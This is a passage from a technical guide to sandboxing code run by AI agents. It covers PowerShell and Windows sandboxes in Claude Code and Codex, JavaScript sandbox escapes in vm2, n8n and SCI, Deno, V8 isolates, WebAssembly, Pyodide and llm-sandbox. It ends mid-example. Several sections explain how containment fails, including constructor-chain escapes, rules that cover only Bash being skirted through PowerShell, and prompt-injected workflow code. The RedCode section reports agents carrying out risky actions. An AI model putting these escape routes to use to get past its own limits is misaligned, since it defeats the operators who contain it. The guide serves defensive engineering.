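A checker can go through the syntax tree and judge each command separately. It can also find direct calls to .NET and ask the user about them. Using PowerShell's parser reduces the risk that the harness and the shell will interpret a line differently, the flaw that the *ParseGap* study found in Bash tools. The parser should come from the PowerShell version that will run the command, since PowerShell 7 accepts `&&` between commands and version 5.1 doesn't.

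The tree still contains `gci` and `r` as the model wrote them, so the checker has to work out the full names. If the line runs a script file, the checker has to parse that file too.

### Constrained Language Mode and execution policy

PowerShell's Constrained Language Mode restricts direct use of .NET. Scripts can still use loops, conditions and the cmdlets that come with Windows, but they can only use .NET types that Microsoft has approved, such as numbers and dates. They can't define classes, compile C# code or call functions on other types, so the `WriteLine` example fails.

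The mode doesn't protect Ana's files. With a few exceptions, Windows cmdlets keep "complete access to system resources", so `Remove-Item` can still delete her work.

A PowerShell session can switch itself into Constrained Language Mode with one line of code, but Microsoft considers this useful only for experiments. An application control policy, a system-wide set of rules about which programs and scripts may run, enforces the mode. According to Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell*, version 7.3 and later on recent versions of Windows can detect the policy and, depending on its rules, run each script normally, run it in Constrained Language Mode, or refuse to run it. Approved scripts can use nearly the full language, so a policy shouldn't approve everything in a folder where the agent can write.

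Windows has two systems for these policies, App Control for Business and the older AppLocker. Microsoft treats Constrained Language Mode as a security feature only with App Control. With AppLocker, it is an extra layer of defence not covered by security servicing. The software company Patch My PC found that in Windows 11 24H2, scripts ran in Full Language Mode even though AppLocker was enforcing its script rules. An operator should therefore check that the policy works by running a test script that prints its language mode.

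Execution policy is a separate feature that controls when PowerShell runs script files. Microsoft's *PowerShell’s Security Guiding Principles* (2008), by Lee Holmes, compares it to a seat belt, as the Node.js documentation does for Node's own permissions. Execution policy helps users avoid running a stranger's script by accident, but they can turn it off or type the script's contents at the prompt. It doesn't block typed commands, and an agent's commands reach PowerShell the same way, so it does little to restrain an agent. Holmes says Windows accounts should limit what users can do, since they determine which files and registry keys a person can use.

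For a few predictable tasks, an administrator can use Just Enough Administration, which sets up remote sessions that allow only chosen commands and block scripting. It is PowerShell's closest equivalent to giving the agent narrow functions.

### Claude Code's PowerShell tool

Claude Code has a PowerShell tool, still in preview, alongside its Bash tool. Whether the PowerShell tool is on depends on the system and on whether the user has installed Git Bash, a version of Bash that comes with Git for Windows.

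| Where Claude Code runs | PowerShell tool | Built-in sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Windows without Git Bash | On | Unavailable |
| Windows with Git Bash | On by default for claude.ai and Console accounts, opt-in through other cloud providers | Unavailable |
| Linux, macOS or WSL2 | Opt-in, requires PowerShell 7 | Available, and covers PowerShell commands |

Setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_USE_POWERSHELL_TOOL` to 1 turns the tool on, and setting it to 0 on Windows turns it off. Claude Code starts PowerShell with execution policy bypassed for that process, although policies that an organisation sets through Group Policy still apply. The bypass reduces security little, for the reasons Holmes describes.

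Claude Code's PowerShell tool has its own permission rules. Before matching a command against them, Claude Code converts common aliases to the cmdlet's name and ignores capitalisation, so `PowerShell(Get-ChildItem *)` also permits `gci`, `dir` and `ls`. Anthropic describes this conversion only for command names, so a rule that includes a parameter's full name may not match shorter forms of that parameter. Claude Code also parses each line into a syntax tree, and every command in the line needs approval.

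Bash rules don't restrict the PowerShell tool, so if an operator forbids `git push` only in Bash, Claude could still run it in PowerShell. On Windows with Git Bash, Anthropic prevents this by turning PowerShell off for the session whenever a rule denies any Bash command. This default is safe but can be confusing, because a rule about one Git command disables a whole shell without warning. Anthropic describes this only for deny rules on Windows, so operators who use rules that require approval, or who enable PowerShell on Linux, should write matching PowerShell rules. Hooks that inspect shell commands also have to cover both tools.

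On Windows, opening a path such as `\\server\share\file` contacts another computer and can send it the user's Windows credentials. Claude Code therefore normally asks before running a read-only command that contains such a path.

The lack of a sandbox on Windows is the most serious limitation. As with Bash, permission rules can't make up for it, and PowerShell's direct access to .NET gives a script even more ways to do what a rule forbids. For work that needs a firm limit on what the agent can do, Anthropic recommends WSL2, a container or a virtual machine.

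### Codex's sandbox on Windows

In September 2025, Codex had no native Windows sandbox, so users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. OpenAI has since built one. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by OpenAI engineer David Wiesen, explains why the existing Windows tools were unsuitable. AppContainer is for programs whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's are not. Windows Sandbox runs a disposable virtual machine, but Codex needs the user's real project and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include the feature. OpenAI could also have marked the project as low-trust so that a low-trust agent could write to it, but other low-trust programs could then have written there too.

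Codex's first design needed no administrator rights. Windows identifies accounts and groups by security identifiers (SIDs), and each folder has an access list of the SIDs that may use it. OpenAI created a SID called `sandbox-write`, which belongs to no real user, and gave it write access to the project except for protected folders such as `.git`. Codex then started commands with a write-restricted token. A token records a process's identity and privileges. With this kind, Windows allows a write only if both the account and at least one SID on a short list in the token have permission. Codex's list contained `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, a group that covers all ordinary users.

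Suppose a PowerShell command tries to create `notes.txt` in Ana's home folder. Ana's account can write there, but normally none of the three listed SIDs can, so Windows refuses. In her project folder, both checks succeed. The result is the same whether PowerShell uses a cmdlet, a .NET function or another program. Registry keys also have access lists, so the same check should apply to them.

The weak point is any folder that Everyone can write to, because it passes the second check even if it is outside the project. Codex warns about these folders, and OpenAI's *Windows* advises removing that write access where appropriate.

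The first design's network limits were much weaker. Codex set environment variables that directed web traffic to a dead address, and made SSH commands fail. Wiesen calls this "advisory", because a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. Windows Firewall could have blocked the connection, but no rule could target only Codex's commands because they ran under the user's own account.

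The current design therefore runs commands under separate Windows accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from the first account only. An administrator has to approve the setup. For each command, Codex starts a small helper program under one of these accounts, and the helper starts the command with a write-restricted token.

OpenAI wanted commands to be able to read what the user can, so the setup gives the sandbox accounts read access to Ana's profile folder and to common system folders. By default, a new account can't read another user's profile folder, and that restriction could have helped keep her keys private. Gadget Hacks cites a GitHub issue in which users complained that an early version gave these accounts access to all of `C:\Users`, and that its permission changes broke SSH and other programs.

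OpenAI calls the current design `elevated` and keeps the first one, `unelevated`, as a fallback. The differences from Linux are mainly in the network limits and in what Codex changes on the machine:

| | Linux | Windows, `elevated` | Windows, `unelevated` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes | Read-only view outside permitted folders | Restricted token and access lists | Restricted token and access lists |
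| Reads by default | Nearly the whole disk | The user's profile and common system folders, among others | Whatever the user can read |
| Network | No outside connection | Firewall blocks the offline account | Variables that programs can ignore |
| Administrator approval | Not normally needed | Needed for setup | Not needed |
| Lasting changes | None needed for the sandbox's view of the disk | Accounts, firewall rules and access lists | Access lists |

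The Windows sandbox depends on settings that persist on the machine, and OpenAI says that moving a project or changing company policy can stop the sandbox from working.

Codex can also switch to `unelevated` when the stronger setup fails, for example because a company laptop doesn't allow new accounts. Unlike Codex's fallback on Linux, this one runs commands even though its network limits are weaker. Anyone relying on the network block should check which mode Codex is using.

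### Native Windows or WSL

Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) runs Linux programs on a Windows computer. Its second version, WSL2, has a real Linux kernel, so Codex and Claude Code can both use bubblewrap there. The older WSL1 lacks the kernel features that bubblewrap needs.

WSL2 alone doesn't separate an agent from Windows, because Linux programs can normally open the Windows disk at `/mnt/c` and start Windows programs. Claude Code's sandbox prevents commands inside it from starting `powershell.exe` and other Windows programs by blocking the Unix socket that WSL uses to pass those requests to Windows. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* suggests running a command outside the sandbox if it needs a Windows program. An agent can use the Linux version of PowerShell inside WSL2, but that version doesn't have the registry drives.

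For Claude Code, WSL2 with the sandbox turned on is the better choice if the project can run on Linux. Work that needs Windows itself is safer in a separate Windows virtual machine, especially when nobody is there to approve commands.

OpenAI recommends running Codex natively on Windows, which it says is faster and equally secure. That is reasonable for the `elevated` setup, but OpenAI says `unelevated` has weaker network isolation. If company policy blocks `elevated`, WSL2 is a better place to run untrusted code, provided the project's tools work on Linux.

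## JavaScript and WebAssembly: n8n, vm2, Pyodide and V8 isolates

Codex and Claude Code run whole programs inside their sandboxes. Other products need to run only a few lines at a time, such as a spreadsheet formula or a script that filters messages. Starting a container for each snippet can take hundreds of milliseconds, so many developers run the code inside the application's own process and rely on the language runtime to confine it.

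Developers call the application around such a sandbox the host, and the functions it offers to the code inside are host functions. If the sandbox fails, the code can use everything the application has, which may include passwords and other users' data.

### How JavaScript objects lead out of a sandbox

Nearly every JavaScript value has a link to a constructor, the function that creates values of its kind. It also inherits from a prototype, an object that all values of that kind share. Changing the prototype affects all of them:

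```js
Array.prototype.first = function () { return this[0]; };

["Ana", "Ben"].first();   // "Ana"
[3, 5, 8].first();        // 3
```

The first line gives every array in the program a function called `first`. A sandboxed script that gained access to the application's own array prototype could replace a function that the application relies on, and the application would run the replacement.

Constructors are more dangerous, because JavaScript's function constructor can turn text into code. Borkent's *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* describes how this defeats the sandbox in SCI, an interpreter for the language Clojure. By default, SCI blocks JavaScript's global objects and the usual syntax for reading an object's properties. But on a JavaScript host, SCI's function for reading array items can read any property of any value. A script can therefore start with a piece of text, follow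 its chain of constructors to the function constructor, and run any JavaScript. In Node.js, that includes code that starts other programs.

Borkent left the function unchanged because existing programs depend on it, and in November 2026 declared the sandbox unsafe on JavaScript hosts unless developers take extra precautions. The main precaution is a Node.js option that stops the runtime from turning text into code. This blocks the last step of the route however a script gets there. The script may still be able to change the application's objects, so Borkent also suggests removing or restricting the functions that can reach arbitrary properties.

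### vm2's long run of escapes

vm2 is a Node.js library that runs untrusted JavaScript in the application's process. It gives the script its own set of basic objects and puts a proxy around each object that passes between the script and the application. A proxy stands in for another object and can intercept every attempt to read, change or call it. If one host object reaches the script without a proxy, the script can follow its constructor back into the application.

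Researchers found so many of these gaps that the maintainers abandoned vm2 in July 2023. According to HackingPassion's *vm2 sandbox escape*, vm2 had received eight security advisories in a year, and its README told people not to use it in production. Developers still downloaded it about a million times a week. According to a contributor cited in Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* (2026), the fault lay in the architecture, because Node.js itself intercepted calls from the sandbox and prevented vm2 from wrapping their arguments properly.

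The maintainers later resumed work, and in January 2026 they disclosed CVE-2026-22709, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The flaw involved promises, the objects JavaScript uses for results that aren't ready yet. A program attaches a callback to a promise, and the runtime calls it when the result arrives. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22709 Detail*, vm2 sanitized the callbacks of its own promises but not those of global promises, which asynchronous functions return. A script could use this gap to run code in the application. Version 3.10.2 fixed the flaw.

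Many more flaws followed. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists more than 40 for 2026, and several describe ways around earlier fixes. These are some of the causes:

| vm2's protection | What it missed |
|---|---|
| Removing host objects from errors before a script sees them | The `cause` property, a newer part of JavaScript; two more advisories describe ways around the repair |
| Making Node.js modules read-only | Scripts could still call a module's functions, which ran with the application's authority |
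| A list of dangerous Node.js modules | The module that starts other programs |
| An allowlist of packages | Permission for a package called `foo` also covered one called `foo2` |
| A time limit | Code that the runtime ran after the script had returned |

Some were ordinary mistakes, such as the package check. Others appeared because the language or runtime changed. One escape worked only on Node.js 26, where a change in the JavaScript engine let scripts bypass a protection that had worked before. A library that tries to intercept every route between objects must be updated whenever JavaScript or Node.js adds a new one.

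In late September, the security threat tracker OffSeq (2026) reported another critical flaw, CVE-2026-100721, in the code that decides which outside modules a script may load.

### n8n: checking the code before it runs

n8n is a tool for automating work across several apps. A workflow might copy each new customer from a web form into a database. Users can include short JavaScript expressions, as well as longer programs in what n8n calls a Code node.

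Where vm2 intercepts operations as a script runs, n8n inspects the code first. It parses an expression into a syntax tree, rejects or rewrites the parts that could lead out of the sandbox, and runs the rest. Between December 2025 and January 2026, researchers disclosed failures in both its JavaScript and Python sandboxes:

| Flaw | What failed | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613 | JavaScript expressions had too little isolation from Node.js | 9.9 | 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0 |
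| CVE-2026-1470 | The expression checker overlooked an old JavaScript feature | 9.9 | 1.123.17, 2.4.5 and 2.5.1 |
| CVE-2026-0863 | The Python checker overlooked a newer feature of error objects | 8.5 | 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2 |

NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* (2025) traces the first flaw to the way n8n evaluated expressions, and ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability Discovered in the n8n Platform (CVE-2025-68613)* (2025) gives its severity. n8n fixed it by restricting what expressions could do. GCVE (2025) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists it as exploited by attackers.

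The new restrictions were not enough. *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape* (Nehorai, 2026) describes the other two flaws, which researchers at JFrog found. The expression checker blocked several properties, including `constructor`, but it had no rule for the `with` statement. This feature, which JavaScript's documentation discourages, lets a program use an object's properties as if they were ordinary variables. The checker therefore accepted a name as a harmless variable even though the running program would resolve it to a forbidden property.

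By default, the Python sandbox blocked all imports and 22 built-in names, including the functions that open files and run text as code. But since Python 3.10, some error objects have carried a reference to the object that caused the error. Programs could combine this reference with Python's text formatting to reach objects that the checker was supposed to keep from them. Nehorai considers this sensitivity to changes in the language a basic weakness of such checkers.

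The damage the Python flaw could do depended on where n8n ran the code. In "Internal" mode, Python ran as a child process on the main n8n machine, and an attacker could take over the whole installation. In the recommended "External" mode, Python ran in a separate container, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the container. The expression flaw was more serious because n8n evaluated expressions in its main process.

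n8n then had to repair the expressions again. n8n's *Security Advisory* describes further escapes and names 2.5.2 as the fixed version in the newest series, so an operator who had stopped at 2.5.1 needed another upgrade.

An attacker needed an account that could create or edit workflows. An agent that builds workflows for its user has that permission, so a web page containing a prompt injection could supply the malicious expression. For operators who can't upgrade immediately, OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-68613* (2025) recommends letting only fully trusted people edit workflows and running n8n with limited system privileges and network access. The restrictions on privileges and network access are worth keeping after the upgrade because they also limit the damage from future flaws.

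### Deno checks the operation instead of the code

JavaScript itself has no way to open a file, so the runtime has to provide a function for it. Deno checks a program's permissions whenever the program calls such a function, even if the program obtained the function by an unusual route.

```bash
deno run --allow-read=data --allow-net=api.example.org report.js
```

This command lets `report.js` read the `data` folder and contact one outside host. The program can't write files, read environment variables or start other programs. The permissions apply to the whole program, including any npm package it imports.

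Two permissions make the rest nearly meaningless. One is `--allow-run`, since Deno's checks don't apply to child processes.

The other is `--allow-ffi`, which lets a program load native code, such as a library compiled from C. Native code runs in Deno's process but calls the kernel directly instead of going through Deno's functions, so it can open any file the user's account can. vm2 had the same problem with two Node.js modules that look harmless, one for cryptography and one for the SQLite database. Allowing either let a script load a native library into the application.

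Both exceptions are common. Many data-processing packages include native code, and build tools start other programs. An agent that needs either one should also run inside a kernel sandbox.

Node.js developers can get something similar from *secure-eval-worker* (Collina, 2026), a package introduced in September. It runs untrusted JavaScript in a separate worker with minimal permissions and resource limits, and provides any other access through host functions. But Node.js doesn't guarantee that its permissions will stop malicious code, so an operator who expects attacks needs an outer boundary here as well.

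### V8 isolates in Cloudflare's Code Mode

V8 is the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, Node.js and Deno. One process can hold many instances of it, called isolates. Each isolate has its own objects and memory, so a script in one can't use an object's constructor to reach another. Isolates can exchange data only through channels that the host sets up.

Cloudflare, which runs websites and code for its customers, uses isolates for Code Mode, a way for agents to call tools by writing programs. Varda, Pai and Gupta, in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, give the example of a chat room. Suppose the user wants to see recent messages about invoices. The agent might write:

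```js
const messages = await chat.getHistory(1000);
return messages.filter(m => m.text.includes("invoice"));
```

The harness has given this program an object called `chat` and, as with Claude's programmatic tool calls, carries out each call outside the sandbox. The program can't post unless the harness provides a function for posting, and it can't send the messages anywhere else if the harness turns off outside connections. According to Cloudflare's *Code Mode*, the isolate has no file system or environment variables, and outside connections are off by default.

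An isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, so it's practical to create a new one for each program and discard it afterwards. A hijacked program then can't leave anything in the isolate for the next program.

If a program has to use an ordinary web service, the harness can inspect each request and add the login before sending it. Varda and colleagues prefer specially written functions where possible. To filter web requests safely, a proxy has to determine what each one will do, taking into account all its headers and parameters. It is easier to write a function that, for example, only fetches messages from a chat service.

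Isolates still depend on V8 having no exploitable bugs, and Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in hypervisors. Cloudflare installs V8 security fixes within hours, adds a second sandbox around the isolates, and separates customers by how risky they appear.

A developer who copies only the isolates gets much weaker protection. The isolated-vm library brings isolates to Node.js. vm2's documentation recommends it as a stronger alternative to vm2, but warns that isolated-vm is in maintenance mode and that developers have to update V8 themselves.

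### WebAssembly's separate memory

WebAssembly is a compact format for programs. Compilers can produce it from C, Rust and other languages, and it runs in browsers or in separate runtimes such as Wasmtime. A WebAssembly program is called a module.

A WebAssembly module normally keeps its data in linear memory, a single block of numbered bytes. An address in the module is a position within that block, and the runtime stops any attempt to read or write past the end. The application's memory lies outside the block, so the module has no address for it.

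WebAssembly also has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection. A module has to import a function from the host for anything beyond calculation. This small module imports one:

```wat
(module
  (import "host" "log" (func $log (param i32)))
  (memory 1)
  (func (export "run")
    i32.const 42
    call $log))
```

The module has one 64-kilobyte page of memory and a function called `run`, which passes the number 42 to the host's `log` function. Whatever else the author adds, the module can affect the outside world only by sending numbers to `log`. It could still run forever, so the host should limit its running time.

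LangChain, which makes software for building agents, uses WebAssembly to confine JavaScript. *Running Untrusted Agent Code Without a Sandbox* (Lovell, 2026) describes the company's interpreter, which is based on QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine written in C, and runs the whole engine as a WebAssembly module. A hostile script that exploits a memory bug in QuickJS can corrupt the engine's memory, but the WebAssembly boundary still separates the script from the application.

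The "sandbox" in Lovell's title means a full remote computer, with files and a shell, from which the operator removes dangerous abilities. LangChain's interpreter starts with only the language itself, and developers add functions to it. One of these functions starts subagents to work on parts of a task. The harness caps the number of subagents running at the same time, as well as the number that any one call may create.

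Because the interpreter's memory is separate, the harness can save it when a program needs a person's approval, shut the interpreter down and restore it days later. The saved copy contains the data the program was working on, so it needs the same protection as the original.

The developer can still give the program all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Lovell imagines a wedding-planning agent that can read the private budget and email suppliers. A hostile reply to an invitation could make the agent read the budget and send a supplier "approved" changes. WebAssembly can't prevent this, because the program uses only functions the developer gave it.

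IronClaw, the security-focused agent that Pirch and colleagues tested, runs its own tools in WebAssembly. These tools can access files only in the agent's workspace and contact only allowlisted web addresses. Tools that IronClaw calls through an MCP server don't run in WebAssembly, so these limits don't apply to them.

### When the WebAssembly runtime has a bug

Wasmtime compiles modules to machine code before running them. A bug in its compiler may let that code read or write outside the module's memory.

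In April 2026, Wasmtime's developers fixed 12 security flaws, including two critical sandbox escapes. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that they found 11 of the 12 with LLM tools in a three-week search. One of the escapes came from a bug in code-translation rules that researchers had formally verified, or mathematically proved correct. Wasmtime had since changed, but nobody had updated the proof to match. Verification with an updated formal model detected the bug.

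Two more escape flaws followed in October, each rated 9.9 for severity. According to The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026), one affected every type of processor and the other only ARM64 chips. Some computers that had received April's fixes were still vulnerable. The maintainers had not reported any attacks.

An attacker can exploit either October flaw only by getting Wasmtime to compile a module they control, so the flaws are most serious for services that accept modules from customers. An agent in LangChain's interpreter writes JavaScript for a module the developer supplies, so it has much less control over the machine code.

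WebAssembly is still less fragile than vm2 despite these flaws, because a module has a small set of instructions and declared imports, while a JavaScript program starts with access to many interlinked objects. But an application that holds valuable secrets shouldn't depend on the compiler alone for isolation.

### Pyodide and its bridge to the host

Pyodide is CPython, the standard Python interpreter, compiled to WebAssembly. Python code inside it can't read the application's memory, but Pyodide needs JavaScript support code to connect Python to its surroundings. In a browser, that JavaScript can do only what a web page can do, but in Node.js it can read files and start programs.

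n8n ran users' Python in Pyodide on Node.js until version 2.0.0. The flaw CVE-2025-68668, with a severity of 9.9, let anyone who could edit workflows run commands on the server with n8n's own privileges. The attacker didn't have to break WebAssembly's memory protection, because the connection to Node.js already led to the server. Version 2.0.0 replaced Pyodide with a new Python runner. This was the sandbox that failed again in January, with CVE-2026-0863.

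Grist, a spreadsheet program that uses Python for its formulas, made a similar mistake. Operators could choose among several sandboxes, one of which ran Pyodide on Node.js. With that setting, CVE-2026-24002 let a malicious document start programs on the server as soon as someone opened it.

Grist fixed the flaw in version 1.7.9 by running Pyodide under Deno. Formulas still run in the same Python interpreter, but Deno now checks the operations that the surrounding JavaScript requests. Operators who couldn't upgrade could switch to gVisor, which handles a program's system calls in a separate layer instead of passing them directly to the host's kernel.

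Reviewers should therefore check which host functions a module can reach, including those in the support code that came with it, because these vary between applications that use WebAssembly.

### NVIDIA's design: running the code in the user's browser

NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes an agent whose model writes Python to draw the charts users ask for. In the simplest version, the server runs this Python itself, so a prompt injection could take over the application and affect other users.

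NVIDIA moves the last step, running the code, to the user's browser. The server sends the user a web page containing the model's Python code and Pyodide, which runs the code in the browser to draw the chart. The server never executes the model's program. Each user's program runs on that user's own computer, and the operator doesn't pay to run it.

The browser normally prevents a page from accessing the user's files and camera, but it doesn't automatically isolate the program from the rest of the page. If the developer puts the chart in the application's main page, a hijacked program may be able to read the conversation there or send requests with the user's login. The developer can prevent much of this by running the chart in an isolated frame and restricting which addresses it can contact.

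Anything the program needs also has to be in the browser. That is fine for a small table of sales figures that the user is allowed to see, but not for a company-wide database password. If the agent needs the program's result for its next step, the server has to accept it from the browser, where the user or the program could have altered it. This design works best for output that the user only looks at, such as a chart.

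### When to add a kernel boundary

vm2's maintainers expect that people will keep finding escapes. They consider the library suitable for code from relatively trusted authors, provided the operator accepts the risk, installs updates promptly and limits files, network access and resources by other means. For code from strangers, they recommend stronger isolation.

Because of prompt injection, an agent's code belongs with the strangers' code if the agent reads web pages, messages or other people's files. Which boundary it needs also depends on what else the process holds and what the code has to do:

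| Use | Suitable boundary |
|---|---|
| Formulas from trusted staff, in a process without secrets | An in-process sandbox, mainly to catch mistakes |
| An agent's short programs that call a few functions | An isolate or WebAssembly, in a separate process with kernel limits |
| Programs from many customers on one server | Isolates or WebAssembly, with further barriers between customers |
| Programs that need a shell or native packages | A container or virtual machine |
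| Charts that only the user looks at | The user's browser, in an isolated frame |

The harness can run the agent's short programs in a helper process that contains only the JavaScript or WebAssembly runtime. The helper has no passwords, and a kernel sandbox such as bubblewrap blocks its access to private files and the network. When a program calls a host function, the helper sends a message to the main application, which checks the request before carrying it out. A program that escapes the runtime is still restricted by the kernel sandbox and has no passwords to steal.

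The kernel can also enforce limits that the runtime handles poorly. For instance, vm2 can restrict the size of a single allocation, but a script can still use up memory with many small ones. vm2's maintainers recommend a memory limit on the whole process or container.

Host functions need their own checks, because neither boundary restricts what they do. For example, the main application could offer a function that emails a report to the user's own address and takes only its text from the program, instead of one that sends email to any address.

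## llm-sandbox: one service for many languages

An agent that has to test a Java class, compile C++ and fit a statistical model in R needs more than a JavaScript runtime. One solution is a service that starts a container for whichever language the model uses. llm-sandbox, an open-source Python library, is a useful example because it separates its language-specific parts from the rest. *LLM Sandbox* (Huynh, 2026) lists Python, JavaScript, Java, C++, Go and R as supported languages, and the library's MCP server also runs Ruby.

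### What changes with the language

Each language has a handler, a small Python class that tells the library how to run a program. LLM Sandbox's *API Reference* shows what a handler contains, and most languages also have a default container image:

| Part | Examples |
|---|---|
| Image | Node.js 22 for JavaScript, Java 11 for Java |
| File extension | `py`, `cpp` |
| Commands | Start the interpreter for Python; compile and then run for C++ |
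| Package installer | pip for Python, npm for JavaScript |
| Import patterns | Text that shows a program is loading a certain module |
| Comment patterns | Text to ignore when looking for imports |
| Chart capture | Extra code that saves a program's charts, for languages that support it |

Adding a language takes little work. The sample handler in LLM Sandbox's *Configuration Guide* is only a few lines long, and its import pattern matches the word `import` followed by the module's name. If a developer copied that pattern for Ruby, which loads libraries with `require`, the filter would not detect any of them.

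To install a package, the base handler appends the requested name to the installer's command. If the model supplies the name, it could inject arguments here too, so the harness should accept only names from an approved list. This check matters most when the operator allows network access during installation and removes it before the program runs.

### What stays the same

The container layer, rather than any of these parts, limits what a running program can reach. All the languages share this layer, which creates a container, copies the program in, runs the handler's commands, collects the output and removes the container.

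The default limits depend on the backend, the software that provides the isolation. With bubblewrap on Linux, llm-sandbox turns off the network and gives the program a private folder to write in. The Docker code in the API reference starts the container as root and adds no limits on network, memory or processes unless the operator supplies them. Huynh's examples for agents turn off the network, limit memory to 512 MB and processes to 128, and stop programs from gaining extra privileges.

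An operator can lose these limits by switching backends. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, doesn't use llm-sandbox's Docker settings, so the operator has to write the limits again in a Kubernetes file. The configuration guide suggests a function that tries Docker, then Podman, then Kubernetes until one works. If the operator has set limits only for Docker, this function could fall back to Kubernetes and run the model's code without them, which is less safe than not running it at all.

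A misspelled setting name might also remove the limits. The code expects `runtime_configs`, but an example in LLM Sandbox's *Security Guide* uses `runtime_config`. Because the code accepts extra named settings, the mistake may not cause an error, so operators should test the limits from inside a container.

llm-sandbox itself has a lot of authority, because it controls Docker's background service. The model should be able to choose the language and the code, but not the image, the user account or the host folders that the container can see. Otherwise a hijacked agent could ask for a container with access to the host's files.

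The library can also keep a pool of containers ready and reuse them, which Huynh says is up to ten times faster. But a program may leave files behind for the next one. A pool that serves several customers therefore needs a reliable way to clean each container, or a rule that each container runs only one program.

### One rule in seven languages

Suppose an operator wants to stop programs from starting other programs. llm-sandbox lets the operator name a forbidden module, and the handler turns the name into a pattern for its language. How well this works depends on where the language keeps the function:

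| Language | A usual way to start a program | What an import filter can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Python | The `os` and `subprocess` modules | `import` or `from` |
| JavaScript on Node.js | The `child_process` module | `import` or `require` |
| Go | The `os/exec` package | `import` |
| C++ | `system`, from the header `cstdlib` | An `#include` that many harmless programs also need |
| Java | `ProcessBuilder`, available in every program | Nothing |
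| R | `system`, available in every program | Nothing |
| Ruby | `system`, available in every program | Nothing |

For the last three, the operator has to write a pattern for the function's name instead. Even modules with the same name can do different things in different languages. Python's `os` can delete files and start programs, while the `os` module in Node.js mainly provides information about the computer, and `fs` deletes files. Forbidding `os` in both languages therefore blocks much less in JavaScript.

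llm-sandbox removes comments before it looks for forbidden patterns, so a comment that mentions `import os` doesn't count as a violation. Each pattern has a severity, and the operator decides how severe a match must be to fail the check. Strings are harder to handle, and the security guide warns that a program may fail the check because it prints a sentence about `os.system()`. The guide also says that the patterns may miss a module that Python loads through a function call.

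The function `is_safe` only reports whether a program passes the check, and `run` will still run a program that failed. A diagram in the LLM Sandbox documentation shows the library rejecting such programs, but this happens only if the developer calls `is_safe` first and doesn't run programs that fail.

### How Pigment used the patterns

Pigment, which makes business planning software, used llm-sandbox for an agent that analyses customers' figures in Python. *Sandboxing LLM-generated code execution* (Blondel, Busser and Loisel, June 2026) describes how the company went from a prototype to a production system in a few weeks.

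The prototype allowed two libraries, NumPy and pandas. Pigment's software checked that the model's code contained no imports, then added the import lines for both libraries itself. The model kept adding imports regardless of its instructions. llm-sandbox needed a running container before it could check the code, so Pigment had to start a container each time the model made this mistake. Pigment solved the problem with a simple search for import lines before creating the container, and the error message included what the model needed to change.

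The search was useful because the model was making an ordinary mistake, not trying to hide an import. It would be much less useful against an attacker. The pandas library itself loads `os`, so code allowed to use pandas can reach `os` without importing it directly. Blondel and colleagues also point out that the patterns need continual updates as people find ways around them. Pigment accepted these weaknesses in a test environment with no production data, but not in production.

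For production, Pigment put the limits around the container. The model's code has no network connection, no credentials and no access to other running programs. The container's main disk is read-only, and its temporary folders are in memory and disappear afterwards. Each container runs one program. Pigment dealt with the simpler risks first and the most complex attacks, such as those on the kernel, last. It uses gVisor to defend against kernel attacks.

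Pigment starts containers quickly without reusing them. It keeps placeholder containers running, and Kubernetes removes one whenever a real program needs the space. A new sandbox starts in one to two seconds, whereas adding a machine could take more than 30. The drawback is that Pigment pays for the placeholders.

The network ban also adds little delay. Some customers have hundreds of thousands of rows of data, which the sandbox could have downloaded from Google's cloud storage if Pigment had given it a connection and a key. Instead, the agent's tool downloads the data and copies it into the container. This takes less than a second for 990,000 rows. For a small dataset, it adds about half a second to an analysis of around 25 seconds.

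### Whether models refuse risky code in every form

Like a pattern match, a model's refusal can depend on how someone writes a request. Guo, Liu and colleagues tested this in *RedCode* (2024). They wrote more than 4,000 tests in Python, Bash and ordinary English, covering 25 kinds of risky action, such as deleting important files. They ran agents based on 19 models in Docker containers, where they could check whether an agent had carried out the action or only talked about it.

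The agents refused requests in ordinary English less often than requests that contained the code. They were more likely to refuse dangerous operating-system actions than code with a serious bug. A separate set of 160 prompts asked for harmful software, and stronger models tended to write software that worked better.

These models are more than two years old, so the results are a poor guide to how often current models refuse. But the design is still good for testing a new tool. A developer who adds R should repeat the agent's refusal tests in R and in plain English, rather than assume the Python results carry over.

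### What compiled languages need

A compiler turns C++, Go or Rust source code into machine code, which the processor runs directly. This causes three practical differences from Python.

The first is that a C++ image needs at least a compiler, a linker and the standard library's files, whereas Pigment uses a "distroless" image, which leaves out most of the usual Linux programs. The operator can compile in one container and copy the finished program into a smaller one. Both containers need limits, because the compiler also processes untrusted code. A few lines of C++ can make it use a great deal of memory or read other files in the container.

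The program also needs a folder it can run from. In the hardened container that Anthropic recommends, the temporary folders have the `noexec` option, so the kernel won't start a program stored there. A C++ program compiled into `/tmp` would fail with "Permission denied". The operator can provide one small folder without that option. This weakens security very little, since Python can already run a script in `/tmp` despite `noexec`, because the kernel only has to start the Python interpreter, which is stored elsewhere.

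A compiled program can make system calls directly, like the native code that bypasses Deno's permissions, so the kernel or another layer outside the program has to enforce its limits. Python code can also make these calls through the `ctypes` module, so adding C++ to a Python container doesn't necessarily give the agent more authority.

### A C++ request from start to finish

Suppose Ana asks her agent to add the numbers from 1 to 100 in C++. The model writes:

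```cpp
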